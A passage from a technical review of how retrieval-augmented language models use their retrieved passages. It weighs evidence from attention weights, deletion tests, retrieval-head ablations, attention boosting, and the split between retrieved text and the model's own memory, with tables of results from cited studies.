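Keeping only the passages behind a model's first answer is useful in practice, but the improvement is weak evidence about influence. Most HotpotQA passages are distractors, so any method that picks out the relevant ones should help. *ContextCite* explains that pruning can help even when the first answer was wrong, since a model can find the right passages and still misread them because of the clutter around them. If the model relied on the wrong passages the first time, pruning won't help.

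The AT2 results appear mainly as charts, but a later study of the same approach, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives exact figures. Kang, Han and colleagues applied the approach to models that reason about images, with image regions as the candidates. They also used 2,000 training examples and 32 random removals for each. The table gives their averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B. Relevance propagation works backwards through the network from the output.

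| Source of the scores | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random numbers could have an LDS of 0.31 rather than zero because they were all positive. Their sum would then rise with the number of regions left in the image, as the model's confidence in its answer probably does. If so, averaged attention, with an LDS of 0.40, is only a little better than counting the regions. Learned coefficients closed most of the remaining gap using the same attention weights. Kang and colleagues also tried small neural networks in place of the linear formula, but these were no more accurate.

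Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but extracting it took tens of thousands of removals for each model. It may take less work in special cases. Ding and colleagues found influential passages on QuoteSum without training on removals, but most of the answers nearly quoted their sources.

### What a 97% accuracy measures

In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to label each token of the retrieved text as used or unused. It was right 97 to 98% of the time for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Half of the test tokens belonged to each class, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

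For each head, the classifier receives the token's share of that head's attention to the retrieved text,

$$r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{i \in C} a_i},$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $C$ is the set of tokens in the retrieved text. Logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each head, much as AT2 does. When Huang and colleagues trained the classifier on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, accuracy still averaged over 95%. A version with only ten heads carried over to new datasets better than one with all of them.

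The accuracy is so high because of how Huang and colleagues labelled the tokens. They chose questions that the model got wrong without the retrieved text and right with it. They labelled a token as used if it belonged to the correct answer, and as unused otherwise. The text as a whole had clearly influenced these answers, but the researchers did not remove individual tokens to see which ones mattered.

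In the bridge example, the token "1932" would count as used in passage A, and also in the bus timetable if it appeared there as a route number. The word "opened" in passage A would count as unused, although without it the model couldn't tell the opening year from the year when construction began. When a question needs two passages, the one that supplies the intermediate step may contain no "used" tokens.

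The classifier has therefore learned to recognise tokens that the model is about to copy. This is much easier than predicting the effect of an arbitrary removal, because certain heads, called retrieval heads, attend strongly to such tokens. Dividing by the total attention to the retrieved text also discards information about how much the model attended to that text. And because the text changed the answer in every training case, the classifier was never trained on an example in which the model ignored it.

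It is still useful for improving answers. When the model gave a wrong answer despite having the right text, the correct token was its second to fourth choice 43% of the time. Huang and colleagues' full method, DAGCD, raises the probability of tokens the classifier marks as used, and raises it more when the model is uncertain. On average, this improved F1 by 8.95% for base models and 1.91% for models tuned to follow instructions.

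### What a deletion can miss

AT2 learns from removals and ContextCite is built on them, so both inherit any faults in the removal test. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that the usual measures can't detect these faults because those measures also depend on removals.

Some of the faults arise because deleting text can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

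A passage can also influence a later part of the answer through an earlier part. Suppose a model reads a birth year in a passage and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old". The test for the second sentence keeps the first one in place, so deleting the passage may have no effect on "34", even though the information came from the passage. This matters for long answers, in which later sentences often build on earlier ones.

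Prompt length, another possible confounder, doesn't seem to matter much. When Jain and Vedam replaced a passage with an unhelpful one on a related topic, accuracy fell to 27.0%, close to the 28.5% after a deletion, so most of the drop must have come from losing the content. In a separate run with no passages, the model still answered 22% of the questions correctly.

### Duplicates and joint dependence

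The more serious problem is that passages can depend on each other. Consider two versions of the bridge question. In one, two passages each give the opening year, so the model needs only one of them. In the other, the question describes the bridge without naming it. One passage gives the bridge's name and the other gives the opening year under that name, so the model needs both. The table shows invented probabilities for the answer "1932".

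| Passages in the prompt | Model needs only one | Model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If either passage alone is enough for the model, deleting one has no effect, so adding the two effects wrongly predicts that deleting both will have none. If the model needs both passages, deleting either lowers the log-odds by 4.4, so adding the effects predicts that deleting both will lower them by 8.8, twice the true figure.

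Deleting passages at random avoids the zeros but doesn't distinguish the two cases. A linear fit to the four rows, without ContextCite's penalty, gives each passage a weight of 2.2 in both cases, because adding a passage raises the log-odds by 4.4 half of the time and by nothing otherwise. In the first case, a passage helps only when the other is missing, and in the second, only when the other is present. The LDS is 0.82 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Shapley values, which Randl and colleagues used, have the same limitation because they give each passage half of the total effect in both cases.

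The problem gets worse with more copies. With five copies of a decisive passage, each copy matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one random deletion out of 16. Its weight falls to about 0.27. In a set of 32 random deletions, only one on average removes all five copies, and there is a 36% chance that none does. In that case, the fit would contain no evidence that the passage mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest checking the fit against a few held-back deletions, but those may not remove all the copies either.

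In the 51 HotpotQA questions that Jain and Vedam tested with paired deletions, removing the first passage lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. The two single effects add up to 0.391, so their sum would understate the joint effect by about a fifth.

These averages don't show how unequal the two passages' effects were. Deleting both passages lowered F1 by only 0.046 more on average than the more harmful single deletion. The more harmful deletion must therefore have lowered F1 by about 0.447, and the other must have raised it by 0.056. For a typical question, one passage accounted for nearly all of the effect, although HotpotQA's questions are supposed to need two. The averages for the two passages look similar because that passage was sometimes the first and sometimes the second.

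In 10 of the 51 questions, deleting both passages did more harm than deleting either one. In seven of these, deleting just one did no harm. Jain and Vedam call the passages in those seven questions complementary and count them as evidence of joint dependence, but the pattern fits substitutes better. If the model had needed both passages, deleting one would have spoiled the answer. In their example, a question about a book series came with two articles, both supposedly required to answer it. The model kept its answer when either article was missing and named a different series when both were, so it needed only one of them.

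Comparing the effects of deleting passages together and one at a time can reveal that they are redundant, but not that the model needs them in combination, because deleting any one essential passage already causes the full damage. To find out whether the model needs the combination, one also has to test it with each passage alone.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Trinh and colleagues measure both properties for the $k$ candidates that a method ranks highest. Let $\text{Acc}$ be the model's accuracy with the candidates named in the subscript. Then

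$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{all but top-}k}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}} .$$

Sufficiency is the share of the benefit from retrieval that the chosen candidates provide on their own. Necessity is the share that disappears without them. If we treat the probabilities in the last table as accuracies, each passage has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0 when the model needs only one of the two. When the model needs both, each passage has a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1.

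Trinh and colleagues also combine the two numbers into a single grade, the square root of their product. That grade is zero in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires the separate numbers.

Real rankings can differ in the same way. With Llama 3 8B, the top candidate from the TokenShapley method had a sufficiency of 0.46 and a necessity of 0.06, which suggests that other candidates contained much the same information. The top candidate from the TracLLM method had a sufficiency of 0.50 and a necessity of 0.75. These figures look noisy, though, because necessity was only 0.38 when TracLLM's top two candidates were removed, about half the value for removing one, and removing more evidence should normally do more harm.

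Necessity can also be low because the fact is already stored in the model's parameters as well as in the passage. Deleting text from the prompt can't remove both copies.

Testing combinations directly is practical for a handful of passages. Ten passages require 10 single deletions and 45 pair deletions. The average TyDi QA article has 166 candidate sentences, so the same tests would take 13,861 runs. AT2 can't replace the pair tests, because it predicts the effect of a joint removal by adding up the separate scores.

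## What happens when attention to the evidence is changed

Deleting a passage shows whether the answer depended on it, but not how the passage influenced the answer. AT2's success doesn't show this either, because a head's attention weights can help predict the effect of a deletion even if other heads carry the passage's information. A more direct test keeps the prompt the same, changes the attention inside the model and measures the effect on the answer.

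In Liu's experiment with hidden codes, competing sentences lowered both accuracy and attention to the true sentence. The lost attention may not have caused the errors, and observation alone can't show whether it did. Raising the attention again, with the competing sentences still in place, would help to answer this.

### Ways to intervene

To block attention to a passage, researchers set its tokens' attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero weight. *Back to the Question* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, blocks attention to distracting images from three increasingly wide sets of positions: the position where the model gives its answer, all the text after the images, and everything outside the distracting images. The wider blocks matter because information from an image can reach the answer through the question's tokens. The paper counts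 the wrong answers that a block corrects separately from the right answers that it makes wrong, since a single accuracy figure could hide both.

When a model can attend to the evidence also matters. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that models could copy a hidden phrase only if they could attend to it while writing the answer. They did not need to attend to the surrounding words at that stage, provided they had done so while reading.

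Blocking A in the bridge example passes its weight to B and C, the same side effect that deletion has. We could instead set A's weight to zero after the softmax and leave the others alone, but then the weights would add up to 0.335, a total the softmax never produces. The usual control is to block a different span of the same length, ideally one with the same total weight. Blocking C, for example, removes only 0.090 of the weight, so it disturbs the head much less than blocking A does. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers, to check whether any interference with those layers does damage.

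Switching off a head means setting its whole output to zero. The control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably in the same layers.

Researchers boost attention to chosen tokens by adding $\log\beta$ to those tokens' scores, which multiplies their unnormalised weights by $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, A's weight rises from 0.665 to 0.799. Researchers have to confirm that the weight changed, and should also try boosting other tokens by the same amount.

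Researchers can also run the model on one prompt with the evidence and one without, then copy an internal vector from one run into the other. If the vector carries the evidence, the answer should move towards the answer from the run that supplied the vector. Researchers can measure how much the copying itself changes the answer by copying a vector from another run without the evidence.

### Retrieval heads

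Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy text from the prompt into the answer. They hid a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. By their definition, a head copies a token when its largest weight falls on a token in the needle and the model writes that same token at that moment. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

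$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies seven tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.7. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called it a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Between 3 and 6% of heads qualified, while 45 to 73% scored zero. The retrieval heads stayed mostly the same after further training, such as training that turns a base model into a chat model.

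The score measures only whether a head's attention matches what the model writes. To test whether the heads matter, Wu and colleagues switched them off, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads reduced performance much less.

With their retrieval heads off, the models still wrote fluently. In one example, the needle was that the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the model's answer was to go to the beach. With only some of the heads off, a model could recover part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park.

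Switching off retrieval heads also hurts performance outside needle tests. On questions about recent news articles, which couldn't have been in Mistral 7B's training data, it lowered F1 by up to 23.1%, while switching off random heads had no significant effect. On standard knowledge and reasoning tests, switching off either kind of head made little difference when the model answered directly. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, switching off retrieval heads lowered performance significantly, presumably because the model had to keep attending to the question and its earlier steps.

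In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing with paragraph-length answers based on retrieved documents. The table gives the percentage of statements that an automatic checker judged to be supported by the documents.

| Retrieval heads switched off | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
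|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 86.4 |
| 25 | 59.2 | 69.2 | 75.7 |
| 50 | 48.2 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| 75 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 67.6 |
| 100 | 35.6 | 41.1 | 51.5 |

Random heads again had no significant effect. (The largest model has five times as many heads as the smallest, so losing 100 of them is a smaller change.)

Huang and colleagues then compared the resulting errors with those the models normally make. Among ordinary unfaithful answers, 48% were incomplete, 40% contained fabrications and 12% were inconsistent. With retrieval heads turned off, the figures were 50%, 36% and 14%. This suggests that ordinary errors may also occur when these heads fail. Similarly, Wu and colleagues had found that when a model with all its heads working made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

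But a match across three broad categories isn't strong evidence of a shared cause. Wu and colleagues also saw errors in which the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text.

Random heads are also a weak control, since about half or more of them never copy anything in the needle test. They may sit at different depths from the retrieval heads. In Qwen3 8B, for instance, the heads that a related method selects for retrieval are in layers 17 to 20 of 36. A stricter control would switch off non-copying heads that are in the same layers and affect the model's internal state just as much. Still, the gap between retrieval heads and random heads is large and appears in many models, so it's reasonable to conclude that models need some of these retrieval heads to carry retrieved text into the answer.

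### Other heads can compensate

That conclusion applies to groups of heads, because others can take over when only a few are off.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test separately to each token the model wrote and found that different heads copied at different steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads copied at each step, but 238 did so at some point. After the model chose a token, they switched off the heads that were copying it and made the model choose again. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of random heads or heads with high average scores.

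When five or more of the active heads were switched off, roughly five to seven of the 20 highest-scoring heads started copying a token they hadn't been copying before. These substitutes weren't enough to preserve accuracy, which fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were off. The size of the drop isn't very surprising, because the procedure identifies the token the model is about to write and disables the heads pointing at it. But because substitution happens immediately, without any retraining, a null result from switching off a few heads can't show that the model wasn't using them.

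Redundancy may also explain a result from Liu and Liu's *Reading Is Not Using* (2026). They inserted a paragraph disclosing a financial risk into material from the annual reports of twelve US companies, then asked a model whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. They measured the paragraph's influence by comparing the probability of "sell" with the average probability when each of five neutral paragraphs replaced it.

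In the main model tested, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the disclosure raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points when the text was 2,000 tokens long. When unrelated text was added to reach 128,000 tokens, the effect was 0.4 points, no larger than that of inserting an irrelevant paragraph. Yet when asked about the disclosure directly, the model gave the correct facts for all twelve companies at every length. So a model can use a passage for one task and make almost no use of it for another, with the same document in the prompt.

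Liu and Liu found heads that, at the moment of decision, attended more to the disclosure than to neutral text in the same place. The most selective head gave the disclosure 1.5% of its attention in the short text and 0.06% in the long one. But blocking these heads' attention to the disclosure in the short text didn't reduce its influence, so their weaker attention in the long text can't by itself explain why the disclosure loses influence there.

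The table gives the effects of blocking in the short text, on a decision score that the disclosure itself raised by about 0.22.

| Attention blocked | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selective heads, to the disclosure | +0.040 | −0.022 to +0.134 |
| Random heads, to the disclosure | +0.029 | −0.033 to +0.129 |
| All heads, to the disclosure | −0.092 | −0.145 to −0.046 |
| All heads, to a neutral paragraph in its place | +0.007 | −0.013 to +0.029 |

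Blocking every head had a clear effect, and the neutral-paragraph control shows that blocking alone didn't cause it. After subtracting the control's effect, Liu and Liu estimate that the block removed 44 to 48% of the disclosure's influence. The exact size is uncertain because earlier runs without matched controls gave −0.054 for the same block, with an interval that included zero.

Much of the remaining influence probably passed through the model's linear attention layers, which have no attention weights to print. The model combines these with ordinary attention layers, and they compress everything read so far into a running summary of fixed size. Liu and Liu let the model read the disclosure, replaced the summary with one from a run with a neutral paragraph, and let it continue. The disclosure's influence fell by 65%, although its text was still available to the ordinary attention layers.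 The reverse swap produced 44% of the influence in a document that didn't contain the disclosure. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two kinds of layer affect each other.) For models of this kind, a heat map leaves out a large part of how a passage influences the answer.

### What happens to the text after attention delivers it

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. They can strengthen, change or override what attention brings in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, looked for the heads and feed-forward layers that respond most to the evidence:

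1. Delete each sentence of the retrieved text in turn, and find the one whose removal changes the model's predictions most along the original answer. They measure the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jain and Wallace used to compare attention weights.
2. Run the model with and without that sentence. Convert the output of each head and each feed-forward layer into probabilities for the next token, using the model's own final layer.
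3. Rank the components by how much these probabilities differ between the two runs.

Most of the highest-ranked heads were in the later layers, and feed-forward layers from the middle of the network onwards also ranked highly. In one example, Qwen2 1.5B was given a passage in which mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and it answered that a mosquito has two. The probability of "two" rose markedly after the feed-forward step in each of the last two layers, so the attention weights alone wouldn't explain how "a pair" became "two".

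The evidence that these components are special is weaker than for retrieval heads. Switching off the top ten heads changed the output by 2.23 on the divergence measure, while switching off ten random heads changed it by 1.53, with a standard deviation of 0.76, so some random sets probably did as much as the chosen one. Li and colleagues also report that two ways of ranking the layers agree, but the rank correlations they print range from 6.65 to 8.06. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the decimal points may be misplaced.

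Another of their experiments shows that a component can respond to the evidence and still do harm. On 200 HotpotQA questions, they weakened the five top-ranked heads and feed-forward layers whenever these moved the prediction away from the response. The share of answers that contradicted the evidence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, a drop of about ten answers, while factual F1 stayed about the same. Weakening random components left the share at 12.7% and lowered F1 from 76.1 to 69.4.

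In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced right and wrong answers from input to output by building an attribution graph for each answer. The nodes are tokens, and the links estimate how much one token contributes to another on the way to the output. To calculate the links, they replaced each feed-forward layer with an approximation built from simpler units and froze the attention weights at their original values, so that the contributions add up exactly within this simplified model. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graphs show how the model used the text it attended to, but not why it attended to that text.

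One study compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B on each of three benchmarks that require several passages. In the graphs for right answers, paths were longer, connections were denser, and layers 8 to 18 played a larger role. In the graphs for wrong answers, more of the activity was in early layers, and a few tokens dominated. A classifier trained on the graphs was about 11.5% more accurate than the model itself at judging whether an answer was right.

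These differences are still observational. The right and wrong answers come from different questions and include written-out reasoning, so a graph's shape may partly reflect how hard the question was or how much the model wrote.

### Giving the evidence more attention, or less

Switching off heads tests whether the model depends on them, not whether more attention would help. If a head already gives the right passage 0.9 of its weight, a boost with $\beta = 2$ raises this only to 0.947. And if the head doesn't carry the passage's content towards the answer, even a large boost may do nothing.

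Dangal and Shakya increased the average attention weight per word on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. This is a relative increase, not the share of all attention that moved. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, their strongest setting multiplied the unnormalised weights of these words by 7.4 in every head, but the average weight rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, probably because the words are so common that they competed mainly with one another.

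Boosting attention did not significantly improve predictions in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. In OPT-1.3B, predictions improved slightly when the relevant distance was 10 to 30 tokens and worsened slightly beyond that. Llama 3.2 3B's predictions seemed to get worse, but that result comes from two runs. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the extra attention only for words five tokens back, so the results at longer distances might mean that the attention never moved there.

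They also argue that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts, but in their own results the model that lost the least attention retrieved best. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B, 90% in Llama 3.2 1B and 92% in GPT-2. In a test with four similar facts, these models ranked the right name first 84%, 58.5% and 10% of the time, respectively. This is weak evidence for either view, because there are only three models and one is a tenth the size of the others.

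Boosting attention can help when it targets relevant text. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B on a task in which each step requires finding the next link of a path in a long list. As the list grew, accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5%, but the total weight they gave it had shrunk, much as the weight on the right document did in Gollapudi and colleagues' experiments.

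Ye and colleagues therefore use the retrieval heads to guide attention in all the others. Before the model writes each token, their method averages the retrieval heads' attention, selects the tokens that account for at least 95% of it (up to 8,192 tokens), and boosts attention to those tokens in every head. On two benchmarks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3 8B's scores by up to 25% in relative terms. The result suggests that too little attention to relevant text was limiting the model. It doesn't show that any single passage was responsible, because the selected text can run to thousands of tokens.

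Guo and colleagues improved answers partly by reducing attention to the retrieved text. Their graphs suggested that when the model answers wrongly, it relies on the passages too early, before it has processed the question properly. In early layers, they strengthened attention among the question's tokens by 50% and halved attention to the retrieved text. At the same time, they strengthened the link between the question and the generated answer in later layers. On 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

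They didn't report the effect of each change separately or try an equally large change elsewhere, and they tested the method on the same questions that had led them to it. So it isn't clear how much of the gain came from reducing attention to the passages. But the result shows that a model can attend less to its evidence in some layers and still answer better, so attention isn't simply a measure of how much the model uses a passage.

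### States that the model never meets

All these experiments put the model in a state its training didn't prepare it for. Huang and colleagues, for instance, switched off heads by setting all their attention weights to zero, which a softmax never does. Later layers have learned to work with what those heads normally add, so some of the damage may come from losing that output rather than from losing the text. Replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts disrupts the model less.

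A control can fail for the same reason. Liu and Liu also blocked all attention to a stretch of text with no relevant content, which should have changed nothing. The average change was small, −0.039, but it varied so much between companies that the 95% interval ran from −0.982 to +0.888, several times the disclosure's effect of 0.22. They reported this as a failed control and relied on the neutral paragraphs instead.

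Their attempt to restore the disclosure's influence in the long documents is a clearer warning. They copied the outputs of the selective heads from a run on the short document into a run on the long one. The decision score rose by 0.206, but it also rose by 0.184 when the copied outputs came from a short document without the disclosure. Random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.124 on average, though with a very wide interval. Only 0.022 of the apparent recovery depended on whether the copied outputs came from a run that included the disclosure, and that difference could easily be chance.

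Changing the text instead worked better. When the model first had to state the facts of the disclosure and then decide with its own statement in view, the disclosure raised the probability of "sell" by 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens, and the probability rose for all twelve companies. Repeating the original paragraph just before the question raised it by only 1.3 points. The form in which the model received the evidence therefore mattered more than how close it was to the decision.

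## Retrieved knowledge against the model's own memory

Blocking or boosting attention to a passage changes what information a model uses from its prompt. Knowledge stored in the model's parameters gets no attention weight, so a passage can receive nearly all of the attention even when the answer comes from that knowledge.

Memory enters the computation elsewhere. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, write a transformer's scores for the next token as a sum:

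$$\text{scores} = \sum_{l,h}\text{Attn}^{l,h}\,W_U + \sum_l \text{FFN}^{l}\,W_U + x_n W_U .$$

The terms are the outputs of all the attention heads, the outputs of all the feed-forward layers, and the vector of the latest token. The matrix $W_U$ turns each term into scores for possible next tokens, though the formula leaves out a normalisation step. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward layers store many of the facts a model learned in training. Attention weights partly describe the outputs of the attention heads, but not the outputs of the feed-forward layers.

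Suppose the model gives probability to only two answers to the bridge question, "1932" and "1928", and passage A adds 2 to the log-odds of "1932". The model's own memory adds a further amount, which can be positive, zero or negative.

| Memory favours | Added by memory | Added by A | Probability of "1932" | Probability without A | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | +3 | +2 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.04 |
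| Neither | 0 | +2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.57 |
| "1928" | −3 | +2 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 1.74 |

A could have the same large weight in all three rows. In the last row, the model still answers "1928" from memory. In the first row, deleting A hardly changes the probability, although A adds as much as it does in the other two rows.

### Staging a conflict

If the passage and the model's memory give the same answer, researchers can't tell which one the model used, so they make the two disagree. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, first collected questions that a model answers correctly with no context, such as "What is the capital of France?" They then put a false sentence in front of each question, such as "The capital of France is Rome." An answer of "Paris" suggests that the model used its memory, and "Rome" suggests that it used the text.

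The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false text.

| False text about | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, in one sentence | 40.8 | 62.5 | 53.7 |
| Capitals, in a longer document | 52.8 | 56.9 | 4.0 |
| Official languages | 57.8 | 58.5 | 80.3 |
| Countries | 62.8 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| Continents | 58.5 | 56.8 | 69.1 |

Llama 2 7B followed the text about languages 80.3% of the time, but it almost always ignored a false capital once another model had rewritten the sentence as a document. So it makes little sense to ask how much a model relies on its context in general. Staged conflicts also differ from typical uses of retrieval. The capital of France probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data, whereas people mostly use retrieval for recent or obscure facts.

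### Attention to a passage can retrieve a memory

Jin and colleagues then looked at how each answer reaches the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In GPT-2 XL, they zeroed the final token's attention to chosen words over a window of nine layers at a time.

When the model would otherwise have answered "Paris", removing attention to "Rome" in the middle and late layers made "Paris" more likely, as expected. But removing attention to "France" in the same false sentence made "Paris" less likely. The model seems to have used the passage's mention of France to recall the real capital.

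This is possible because a token's vector can hold more than what the text says. According to Jin and colleagues, early feed-forward layers add stored information to the vector for "France", and later attention heads carry some of it to the final token. A heat map would show those heads attending to the retrieved passage, and a reader would count their weight as reliance on the passage. In the bridge example, attention to the bridge's name in passage A could likewise bring in "1928" from the model's memory.

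Some heads mostly do this, and others mostly copy from the text. Jin and colleagues call them memory heads and context heads, and found both kinds in the middle and late layers. Their method of finding them, path patching, tests one head at a time:

1. Run the model on the conflicting prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run it again with an "unknown" token in place of the false answer, and record the outputs again.
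3. Repeat the first run with every head frozen at its original output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the second run.
4. Measure how far the gap between the probabilities of the false and the true answer changes.

A similar procedure scores the heads for memory. To make the models rely on memory, Jin and colleagues then switched off the heads that worked against it. On average over eight models, the share of answers about capitals that came from memory rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off the heads that worked against the text raised the share that followed the text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

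The heads affected questions about official languages as well as capitals. With the same heads switched off, Llama 2 7B answered 73.7% of the language questions from memory, up from 18.8%. On 1,000 ordinary questions with five retrieved passages each, favouring the text improved recall of the correct answer by 6.2% on average.

This is good evidence that the balance between the two sources depends partly on which heads are active. It also suggests another reason why a plain average over heads predicts influence so badly, which is that the average combines heads that copy a passage with heads that use it as a cue for recall. But the models are old, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues also warn that these heads may have other functions, and they didn't check what else the models lost.

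### Scoring the two sources separately

Sun and colleagues tried to measure how much a model uses context and memory in ordinary answers, without creating a conflict between the two. They focused on hallucinations, meaning statements that the retrieved text contradicts or doesn't support, in cases where that text is accurate and relevant.

Their external context score belongs to a single head. It takes the 10% of retrieved tokens to which the head attends most, $I$, averages their vectors in the last layer, and compares the average with the last-layer vector $x_n$ of the token at which the model is generating:

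$$E = \cos\Big(x_n,\ \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j\Big).$$

Their parametric knowledge score belongs to a feed-forward layer. It converts the model's internal state just before and just after the layer into probabilities for the next token, $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$, and measures how far they differ:

$$P = \text{JSD}\big(q_{\text{before}},\ q_{\text{after}}\big).$$

RAGTruth is a dataset of model answers in which people marked the hallucinations. For its Llama 2 7B answers, the average context score was higher for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The parametric score was higher for the hallucinated answers in the later layers.

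A detector that combines the two scores did better than earlier methods, though not always by much. Given one hallucinated and one truthful answer from RAGTruth, its best version would rate the hallucinated one more suspect 74.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the best earlier method. On a second dataset, the figures were 79.5% and 71.1%.

Neither score measures exactly what its name suggests. The parametric score counts any change that a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction. When Qwen2's input said that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", feed-forward layers raised the probability of "two". The score would have counted this as memory, although the passage supplied the fact. The context score depends on how similar the answer is to the attended text, so an answer from memory that matches the passage would also score high. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are proxies.

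They also tested whether the components causally affect truthfulness by replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplying the outputs of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Each change reduced the likelihood of truthful answers much more than the same change to other components. The comparison for the heads is fairly strict because the control heads came from the same layers as the copying heads, but multiplying a layer's output by ten is a crude test.

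### Evidence found but not used

A low context score could mean that the heads attended to the wrong text, or that they attended to the right text and the model then lost the information. To find out which was more common, Sun and colleagues took the hallucinated parts of Llama 2 7B's answers and identified the stretch of retrieved text that received the most attention while the model wrote them. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they found that this stretch revealed the conflict with the answer in 77.5% of cases.

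For most of these errors, the model was attending to the text that contradicted its false statement. This is about the most direct evidence available that attention to the right passage doesn't guarantee an answer based on it. The evidence is limited because Sun and colleagues report no figure for randomly chosen stretches, and GPT-4o did all the judging. It also doesn't prove that the false statements came from memory, since a model can misread a passage.

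Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, put more of the blame on attention. They track the two scores through the network by computing, for each token of the answer, the parametric share of the total up to layer $l$:

$$CR^{l} = \frac{\sum_{k \le l} PS^{k}}{\sum_{k \le l}\big(PS^{k} + ES^{k}\big)},$$

where $PS$ and $ES$ are normalised versions of the parametric and context scores. For hallucinated and factual tokens, this share is nearly the same in the early layers and separates in the middle to late ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that attention there fails to bring in enough of the evidence, which lets parametric knowledge dominate.

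The remedy works only on those layers. It treats the passage tokens that receive the most attention as anchors, then compares every token's value vector with theirs. Tokens that resemble the anchors get more weight, and the others get less. On HotpotQA, this raised a measure of agreement with the retrieved evidence from 60.3 to 73.1, compared with 71.1 for the best rival method. The method came first on four of six datasets, although the paper's text says it came first on all six. All the models tested were Llama models.

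This remedy's success fits Sun and colleagues' explanation at least as well as Shi and colleagues' own. The anchors are the tokens that already have the most attention. If attention had mostly been on the wrong text, boosting whatever resembled the anchors should have made the answers worse. More likely, the heads had often attended to the evidence, but their signal was too weak to persist through the later layers, so amplifying it helped. The diverging scores can't show which explanation is right, because a low context score is compatible with both.

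### Documents that seem only to confirm

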